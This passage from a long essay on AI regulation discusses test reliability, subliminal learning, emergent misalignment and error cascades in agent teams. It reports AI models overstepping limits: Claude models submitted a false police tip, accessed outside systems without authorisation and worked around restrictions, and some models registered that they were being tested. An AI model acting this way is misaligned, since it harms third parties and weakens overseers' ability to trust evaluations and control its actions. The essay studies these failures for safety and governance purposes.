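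Ahern, a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin, warned in 2025 that interpretations of the law might differ between national sandboxes, which would tempt companies to choose the sandbox that suits them best. To avoid this fragmentation, Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to set common rules, including rules on who may take part. The Commission adopted them on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). It is too early to tell whether they will keep companies from seeking out the most lenient sandbox.

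On 4 December, EU governments also agreed on principles for sandboxes in general, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a recommendation, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes as non-binding.

Companies can choose whether to join the AI Act's sandboxes. This makes the sandboxes more attractive to small firms that need advice, but a company that suspects a serious fault in its product has a reason not to apply. Good results inside a sandbox are therefore weak evidence about the systems outside it.

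### Too many uses to count

Kaivanto does not think this method works for foundation models. A regulator can't estimate how bad each error would be without knowing how people will use a system, and a foundation model has an open-ended range of uses. Careful users follow the instructions, careless ones misuse the model by accident, and malicious ones look for ways to do harm, perhaps by combining it with other tools. People can also run some models on their own computers, in any country. Kaivanto would therefore put particular applications in a sandbox, but not the models behind them.

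That division is sensible, but the Tortus trial suggests that it is not clear-cut. A note-taking program seems to have a narrow purpose, yet its language model produced material outside that purpose in a large share of notes. A regulator who had counted only the harms of bad note-taking would have missed some of the risk.

Connections between systems make the costs harder to estimate too. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that weighing costs and benefits can itself support precaution when AI systems are closely connected to other systems, because of feedback and cascading failures. In Kaivanto's model, these connections would raise C_allow, though we may not know by how much.

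The best rule depends heavily on how much worse one mistake is than the other, so uncertainty about that ratio matters. In the example with d′ = 2, the best rule blocks 56% of safe systems when wrongly allowing a harmful system is 90 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one. It blocks only 16% if the true ratio is 9, and 90% if it is 900. Companies and campaigners can easily disagree by a factor of ten, so the formula will rarely settle an argument between them, though it does show which number they disagree about. Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will contest the figures, and presents the model more as a way to structure the discussion than as a source of exact answers.

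### People who distrust the tests

A good test reduces disagreement only among people who believe its results. For someone who thinks the scientists are incompetent or in the pay of the industry, d′ is effectively zero, however good the test is.

Suppose Maria and Jonas agree that 10% of systems are harmful, but Maria thinks wrongly allowing one is 10 times as bad as wrongly blocking one, and Jonas thinks it is 8 times as bad. If both trust a test with d′ = 2, they want nearly the same policy. Maria's rule blocks about 17% of safe systems and Jonas's blocks about 14%. If neither trusts the test, they can only compare average losses, and their small disagreement leads to opposite policies. Counting a wrongly blocked system as a loss of 1, the expected loss from blocking any system is 0.9. The expected loss from allowing it is 1.0 by Maria's estimate, so she wants to block everything, and 0.8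 by Jonas's, so he wants to allow everything.

Kaivanto expects public debate about AI to polarise in this way where trust in science and regulators breaks down. Some evidence suggests that trust affects what people want from regulators. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a finding that people who trust technology companies more are more willing to let them regulate themselves. The British commission, which heard from more than 12,000 people, found broad support for AI in healthcare, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is in use. Neither result tests Kaivanto's prediction directly, but both suggest that regulators should publish how they test systems and let outsiders check the results, since tests that the public does not trust will not reduce polarisation.

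### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to put a price on certain harms. Psychologists call the values behind such refusals protected values. Kaivanto's example is a person who holds all life in an ecosystem sacred and would not accept the extinction of a single species for any economic gain. Someone might feel the same way about letting a machine decide to kill a person, even if tests showed that it made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

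In the model, refusing any trade-off between the two errors amounts to giving one of them an infinite cost, as Taleb and colleagues do with ruin. If C_allow is infinite, the cut-off is infinitely low and every system fails, however good the test is. If C_block is infinite, every system passes. The strong forms of the two principles therefore require opposite decisions, and no better test or trial can reconcile them.

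Kaivanto excludes infinite costs because they conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. That keeps the mathematics consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks some things should not be traded for any benefit. Governments already ban torture, for instance, without first estimating what it might achieve. A legislature could likewise forbid a few uses of AI outright and leave regulators to weigh both kinds of mistake for the rest.

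## Whether the behaviour of a model trained without labels can be known before release

Weighing the two kinds of mistake requires a test that separates safe systems from harmful ones. Such a test is hard to build for a model that learned without labels, because there are no labelled answers to check its behaviour against. Developers can measure how well the model does its training task, such as predicting the next word or placing similar images close together, but a good score does not show which patterns the model uses or what else it has learned.

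### Patient groups that turn out to be scanners

In a hypothetical hospital, an old scanner in the emergency department took 500 chest X-rays and a new scanner in the outpatient clinic took another 500. Of these patients, 400 from the emergency department and 50 from the clinic have pneumonia. The old scanner's images are slightly grainier. When the hospital uses a program to sort all 1,000 images into two groups by similarity, the program sorts them by grain.

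The result looks like a medical discovery, because 80% of the patients in one group have pneumonia, compared with 10% in the other. If doctors treat the first group as ill and the second as healthy, they classify 850 patients (400 + 450) correctly, or 85%. Holding back some images for a final test does not expose the mistake, since those images come from the same two scanners.

Then the hospital starts sending each patient to whichever scanner is free. Now 45% of the patients in each group have pneumonia, and the program is right half the time. If the hospital instead replaces the old scanner with a second new one, the program puts everyone in the healthy group and misses all 450 cases.

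Simply testing the program on patients from one scanner would have revealed this problem, because it cannot distinguish ill from healthy patients scanned on the same machine. But someone has to suspect the scanner before they would think to run that test. A radiographer might, but the program's developer may not know that the hospital has two scanners.

### False cues in real models

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined anomaly detectors, which learn what normal examples look like and flag whatever differs. Every detector in the study relied on false cues in at least some cases.

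Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found the same problem in foundation models. One of their tests imitated the early pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed. They combined a large, older collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had no COVID cases, with a smaller collection from many sources, which included patients with and without COVID. They then trained a simple classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned from medical images and their captions.

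The classifier was 88.6% accurate on 140 test images. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, but in the mixed collection it diagnosed COVID in 10 of the 25 patients who did not have it (40%). Including the 45 easy NIH images lowered the overall false alarm rate to 10 in 70, or 14%.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that traces the similarity between two images back to the parts responsible for it. It showed that PubMedCLIP rated COVID X-rays as similar because of written annotations on the images. The method didn't need information about which collection an image came from, so nobody had to suspect the source in advance.

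Kauffmann and colleagues also tested models on photographs of trucks, fish and factory products:

| Model and task | False cue | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, telling trucks apart | A logo in the corner | 85.0% correct | 80.5% with the logo on every image |
| SimCLR, telling fish apart | People in the picture | 82.2% correct | 78.6% on pictures with people |
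| Barlow Twins, telling fish apart | People in the picture | 83.1% correct | 75.6% on pictures with people |
| D2Neighbors, finding factory defects | Fine-grained image noise | 4% of defects missed | 26% missed with new resizing software |

A supervised model lost at most two percentage points on the same truck and fish tests. The factory result is the most worrying, because the new software improved the pictures. It smoothed away the noise that the detector had relied on, so defective products began to look normal.

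More data might not solve the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, for example, train models to match different crops of the same picture. If there is a person in the middle of the picture, the models can use the person to match the crops and ignore the fish.

Once researchers know the cue, they can often remove it. When Kauffmann and colleagues deleted the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. Slightly blurring the factory pictures also restored most of the detector's performance. But they had simulated the changes in conditions, and they needed labelled test images to measure how much performance fell. A person also had to recognise that a logo is irrelevant to the type of truck, which is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar pattern in 500 blood measurements is relevant.

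### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

People can see a false cue in the data, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which people see nothing relevant. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. Then they fine-tune a second copy, the student, by training it further on the remaining replies. The student never receives the instruction, but it often starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

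Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller, downloadable model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for a related model that handles both text and images. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers, and the students did so in 42%. When the teacher had instructions to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, so the topic had passed on without the attitude. This did not happen with every trait, as students rarely chose crimson as their favourite colour if their teacher hated it.

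Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the process for ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on each one's numbers, and continued down the line. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate was 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten, while the original model did not mention an owl in any of 300 answers. (Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their replies were usable, so other teachers might give different rates.)

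They also found that a model can have a trait that does not show in its answers. When they removed the system prompt, the standing instruction that normally opens a conversation, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. Yet their internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-loving teachers on every question.

Nief and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they fine-tuned student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The system prompt during fine-tuning named ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers. When the prompt named Qwen instead, the rate was 0.9%, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the preference.

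Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. In their experiments it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra parameters, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect by training all the parameters of a much smaller model.

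Cloud and colleagues had also suggested that teacher and student must start from the same model, but Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, though it was far weaker. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When they had started from different parameters and read their data in a different order, only 19% did. Among these students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when the models were the same and 0.8 when they were different.

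Developers can partly predict which traits will pass on. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts a teacher's internal activity, and added the same shift to an untrained copy. If the copy then named the animal, students usually acquired the preference. Across 16 animals the correlation was 0.75, and preferences for the four animals for which the shift had no effect did not pass on. Tang and colleagues found that a similar measure no longer predicted transfer once they took into account how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. The strength of the teacher's preference is also easier to measure.

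Both predictions require someone to know which trait to look for. So do the existing methods for preventing transfer, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that testing only for the teacher's trait can miss effects, because a student may pick up a related trait instead. Scrambling the data, a more general defence, may not fully prevent transfer. Earlier work summarised in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, but when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect survived in one family of models.

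### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data can also change a model in ways that the data's obvious meaning does not suggest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model to write insecure computer code. The model then also gave harmful or hostile replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, produced the effect with other narrow subjects, including risky financial advice. They also fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using the most popular answers for one set of models and the most unpopular answers to the same questions for another. The unpopular answers did more damage, but even the popular ones made the models somewhat worse on unrelated questions. A company therefore can't assume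 that harmless training data will leave a model's general behaviour unchanged.

The damage varied between questions. On a scale where higher means less harmful, a model could score 73 on one question and 99 on another, so a short list of test questions could easily miss the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the scores from a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning, and could account for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. However, they needed the scores on some questions after fine-tuning to predict the others. The method can help a developer decide where to look once the damage has happened, but it would not have revealed in advance that insecure code leads to hostility.

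### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear in large models but not in small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes their conclusion that nobody can predict such abilities "by simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these abilities may only seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers measure performance.

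Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰. When p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model's accuracy on each symbol improves steadily, but its score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

This explanation makes forecasting easier, because researchers can track p instead of the score. But the leap can still be harmful. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails unless every step works, its chance of success follows the same steep curve.

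Later researchers looked for better predictors than size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues tie new abilities to a model's prediction error in training, and call an ability emergent if it appears only in models whose error is below a certain threshold. Lu and colleagues attribute many apparent abilities to the use of examples in the prompt, together with memory and knowledge of language. Researchers might use Du's account to forecast when the next model will gain an ability, but they can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it, so these forecasts work better for abilities already seen than for new ones.

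### What tests before release can show

Developers can test for any behaviour they can name. If they worry that a model will explain how to make a virus, they can ask it to in thousands of ways and count how often it does. They can also repeat the tests after each round of fine-tuning, which would catch many cases of emergent misalignment.

Covering the conditions of use is harder. If a model misbehaves under only one of 1,000 possible system prompts, a tester who tries 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing the failure. A company that sells a single product can at least test the exact prompt it will use, but the developer of a foundation model cannot, because its customers write their own prompts. The developer has even less control over failures that arise when the model exchanges outputs with other systems.

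A model may also register that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases from Anthropic's examination of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model's internal activity indicated that it believed it was being tested, but its answers did not mention a test. Anthropic reports in the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that signs of this belief appeared on 26% of the problems in a coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. A test may therefore not be a fair sample of how a model will behave in use, although these figures do not show that the belief changed the model's behaviour.

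Testers have often relied on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

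### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings directly. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain those workings completely by breaking a model into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritises work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

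Some of the most useful tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one with two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Automated investigators were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they used this tool, even without the model's training data. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a different technique to find concepts that are ready to appear in a model's output but may be missing from its answer.

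Tools of this kind address the main weakness of ordinary tests, which is that a tester has to guess the trait in advance. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that compares a student's parameters with the original model's and lists the words the changes favour. It identified the hidden trait in nearly every student.

Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that translate their activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One possible reason for caution is that training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers representing the activity, and does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, but there may not be time to do this during live monitoring.

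Such tools are also better at revealing misalignment than at ruling it out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Researchers who find no plan to deceive may have looked in the wrong place.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in very large models, and that earlier researchers mistook fixable design problems for hopeless tangles. Even if he is right, developers would still have to work out how billions of understandable parts behave together on untried inputs.

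### What each position can use

Taleb and colleagues require near-certainty that an action is safe wherever ruin is possible, and no current test or interpretability tool can provide it. Vo and colleagues found a preference for owls beneath normal behaviour, which illustrates why a clean test result is not enough. But that preference is harmless, and being unable to fully predict a model does not show that it could cause ruin. For a model that could cause ruin, the evidence favours strictly limiting what it can reach over relying on tests of the model itself.

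People who treat precaution as a way of investigating unknown risks can cite the X-ray study, where finding out why the model succeeded was more informative than its score. Clinical decision support is an obvious place to require the same check. The study is also a partial answer to the complaint that such investigations never end, because the researchers found several false cues, removed two and measured the improvement.

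Researchers discovered subliminal learning and emergent misalignment by experimenting, which also supports Thierer's claim that only experience reveals certain faults. A regulator writing rules in 2020 would probably not have thought of either. However, researchers found both in the laboratory before anyone was hurt, which is a strong argument for letting people experiment on models but a much weaker one for releasing them by default. Waiting for complaints is dangerous, as the factory detector shows, because a manager who sees fewer products flagged may conclude that quality has improved.

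The main lesson for Kaivanto's method is that a test can look better than it is. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 systems are harmful, and wrongly allowing one is 90 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one. A regulator who believes that the test has a d′ of 2 sets the cut-off at −0.15 and expects to catch 98% of the harmful systems. If false cues inflated the test results and the true d′ is 1, that cut-off catches only about 88%. Counting each wrongly blocked safe system as 1, the total loss from errors is then about 1,630, compared with 900 for blocking everything. Trusting the test too much is worse here than having no test, so the regulator should check the test under conditions that the developer did not choose.

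## How errors and side effects spread between connected systems, and how they can be anticipated

Components that pass every test can still make an unreliable system. If a task takes 100 steps and each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A checker that catches and corrects 90% of the errors leaves 1 faulty step in 1,000 and raises the success rate to 90%. A checker prone to the same errors as the system might catch only half of them, for a success rate of 61%.

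If each step fails with probability e and the checker catches a fraction c of the failures, then

chance that all n steps succeed = [1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any uncorrected error ruins the task. Real chains often fail less than the formula predicts, because a later step may repair an earlier mistake. Short trials can still be misleading. A developer who tested the same system on ten-step tasks without any checker would see a 90% success rate.

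### When one fault causes others

In a network, one wrong output can mislead several systems at once. Suppose each program in a hospital sends its output to six others, and a wrong output has a 15% chance of causing a new fault in each of them. One fault then causes an average of R = 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 further faults, and each of those causes 0.9 more. When R is below 1, one fault leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) faults, including the original, which is ten here. If the hospital connects each program to eight others, R rises to 1.2 and each round of faults is larger than the last on average. After twenty rounds, the average total is 225 faults. The growth stops only when there are no more programs to affect or someone steps in. Checks that stop half of the faults on every connection would reduce R to 0.6 and the total to 2.5.

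These figures are averages, and chance strongly affects how far any single fault spreads. Even when R is 1.2, about 65% of faults in this example die out by themselves. Three separate faults would all die out about 27% of the time, so a hospital could have three harmless faults in a row and wrongly conclude that its network is stable.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) derives a similar threshold for teams of AI agents built on language models. An error spreads at first if

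β × ρ > δ

Here β is the rate at which an agent picks up an error from another agent, δ is the rate at which agents recover, and ρ measures how densely the team is connected. If every agent exchanges messages with k others, ρ is k. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.4, and every agent exchanging messages with all the others, an error dies out in a team of four because 0.1 × 3 is less than 0.4, but spreads in a team of six because 0.1 × 5 is greater than 0.4.

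The model's curves closely matched how errors grew in real teams, whether the agents worked in a chain, around a central hub or as equals. But the researchers had fitted the curves to that growth, so the match is better evidence that the model can describe how errors spread than that it can predict how they will spread in a new team.

The threshold supports Taleb and colleagues' suggestion that investigators study how a system is connected even when they can't say what might fail. A hospital that can't predict its models' errors can still reduce R by removing connections or adding checks.

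### Dependencies that nobody recorded

People can count the connections between systems only if they know about them. In 2015, D. Sculley and other engineers at Google described how machine learning creates dependencies that are easy to miss. A learned model mixes all its inputs, so changing one input can alter the weight given to the others. They summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". They also warned that other teams may start to use a model's output without telling the people who maintain it.

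For example, a hospital model might score each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The bed office discovers the scores and starts reserving an intensive care bed for everyone above 0.7, which is 5% of patients. Then the model's developers release a more accurate version whose scores happen to be lower, so only 2% of patients score above 0.7. The doctors get better predictions, but the bed office reserves too few beds. The developers tested their change properly but didn't know that the bed office was using the scores.

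Ordinary software can have the same problem. In late July 2012, engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital began installing new code, but it reached only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that still activated an old, disused program on the eighth server. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August. Such dependencies are harder to find in learned models because nobody wrote the rules that connect the inputs to the output, so engineers can't look them up.

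Systems can also affect each other without exchanging messages, because each one changes the data that the other learns from. For example, a triage program might send patients to whichever ward has the most nurses, while a separate staffing program assigns nurses according to recent patient numbers. If a ward happens to get 10% fewer patients one week, the staffing program might cut its nurses by 8%, the triage program might then send it another 8% fewer patients, and the cycle would repeat. If each round passes on 80% of the previous change and the effects simply add up, the ward eventually loses 10% ÷ (1 − 0.8), or half of its patients, even though both programs are working as designed.

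*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking every component cannot replace checking the whole system, and that the results have to reach someone who can act on them. In a hospital, that would be a manager who sees patient and nurse numbers together.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A common way to catch a model's errors is to ask another model to check its work. This works better when the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

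| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

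Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks, because some official answers may be mistaken. When that happens, two good models will both give the right answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error. Faulty questions would also help explain why the most accurate models agree so often. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they used human ratings as the comparison, in a test where 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions.

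A checker can miss many more errors when its wrong answers often match the first model's. Suppose the checker also gets half of the first model's wrong steps wrong, and that any disagreement between the two leads to a correction. If they give the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, 17% of the first model's errors get through, and the 100-step chain succeeds 85% of the time. If they do so in 60% of those cases, 30% get through and the chain succeeds 74% of the time.

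Adding more checkers helps less when they miss the same errors. Two checkers that each catch 90% of errors, and miss them independently, together catch 99%. If the second checker is a copy of the first, the two still catch only 90%.

Shared errors also affect people who deal with many organisations. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. All the employers were hiring for the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it. Still, if one employer's model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may underrate them too.

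### Bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia offers an unusually complete record of many automated systems working in the same place. Volunteers run small programs, called bots, that fix spelling, undo vandalism and add links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2016) studied the encyclopedia's first ten years in 13 languages. It identified 1,549 bots and counted how often one undid another's edit by restoring an earlier version of an article.

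Over ten years, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on the English Wikipedia, 24 times on the German and 185 times on the Portuguese. Human editors on the English site undid each other's edits only about three times each, but they also made far fewer edits. When two bots reversed each other, a month typically passed between one reversal and the next, and some exchanges went on for years. Most exchanges involved bots that maintained links between the language editions, which had slightly different naming rules. The bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate.

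A later study, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), suggests that little of this was conflict. It sorted the reversals by what the bots were doing. On English articles, 45% came from repairs to redirects (pages that send readers to another title) and 49% from work on links between languages. If an article moves to a new title and then back again, a bot that keeps the redirects correct has to restore an earlier version. The researchers identified only 1.39% of the reversals as fights, although they may have missed some. At that rate, about 1.5 of the earlier average of 105 reversals per bot in ten years would be hostile.

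The Wikipedia bots are therefore weaker evidence of runaway interaction than their fame suggests. They show how easily a count of interactions can mislead, because the count does not show what each reversal was for. The conflict also seems to have had a simple remedy that did not require improving the individual bots. In 2013, Wikipedia began to keep its language links in one shared database, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believe that this ended the conflict they had observed.

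### How teams of AI agents fail

Teams of language-model agents can fail in more ways than Wikipedia's early bots, which followed fixed rules, because the agents divide up a task, send each other messages in ordinary language and combine the results.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a list of 14 types of failure, based on logs from seven systems for running teams of AI agents. Human experts developed the categories, and a language model then applied them to more than 1,600 logs. The failures fall into three groups: poor design of the system or its instructions, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that, under these categories, misunderstandings between agents account for 32.3% of failures. Among the individual types, agents that carry on when they should have asked for clarification account for 6.8%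 of failures, and checks that approve a wrong result account for 9.1%.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough to prevent these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. That is true of human organisations, but logs from one period's models can't show how later models will behave. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, finds that different models have different typical failures, so the choice of model matters too.

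Later researchers have recognised some of the same failures in new settings. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which one agent's correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised each other's answers. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third case did not fit any single type on the list, which suggests that the list is useful but incomplete.

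Whether a team of agents makes more mistakes than a single agent depends on how the team is organised. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most recent from 2025. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

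| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate compared with one agent | Extra work caused by errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, whose answers are simply joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| A coordinator that assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| A coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

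Kim, Gu and colleagues write that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times (last column), but this figure is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work their errors cause. It cannot mean that a team fails 17 times as often as one agent, because a single agent already failed on 53% of the tasks. In the experiment, independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit, which is that a team of n agents cannot fail more than n times as often as one if errors are independent. The 17.2 figure also did not help predict which teams would succeed once the researchers accounted for other differences, such as how efficiently the agents worked.

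Checking reduced some kinds of error. In 16 to 25% of cases, single agents overlooked something they had already established. The rate was 8% when a coordinator combined the agents' work and 24% when the agents worked independently. But communication also creates new ways to fail. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments affected 1.8% of cases with a coordinator, and 12.4% when the agents could also message each other directly.

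The type of task mattered more than how the agents were arranged. On financial analysis, where agents can study different documents at the same time, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, teams did 39 to 70% worse. Whether connected agents are riskier than one agent therefore depends on the task. The teams were also small, and their agents worked toward one goal for one organization, so the results are weak evidence about thousands of agents that belong to rival companies.

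### A false tip to the police

Errors can also spread outside the system. A side effect is a change that a system causes outside its task, and it often affects people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several such cases. Claude models that Anthropic was testing or using internally ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms and accessed data they were not supposed to have. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

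The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

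Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In terms of the earlier calculation, the fault caused no further faults because another organisation's spam check stopped it. That is reassuring for one tip, but Anthropic had not arranged the check and could not have relied on it. A more convincing message might have led detectives to search for a witness who did not exist.

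The instructions listed forbidden actions, and such a list covers only what its writers thought of. A list of permitted actions is safer, because anything the writers forgot is then forbidden. It also makes an agent less useful, since the agent has to stop and ask more often, but that seems a minor drawback for a test on live websites that belong to strangers.

More serious incidents had also taken a long time to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 logs. That search missed some relevant logs, so a case from January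 went unnoticed until August. The company then searched roughly 481 million logs. A first scan selected 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar severity.

All four tests came from the same outside partner, so the four incidents had a common source. The long delays are the more general problem, because even if a company keeps complete logs and can reconstruct what happened months later, side effects can spread in the meantime.

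Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training, because most of the actions in the October report came from models that worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In principle this reduces detection time from months to less than a second, but only for behaviour the classifier recognises, and it might not recognise filling in an ordinary web form as an escape.

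### Tracing who controls what

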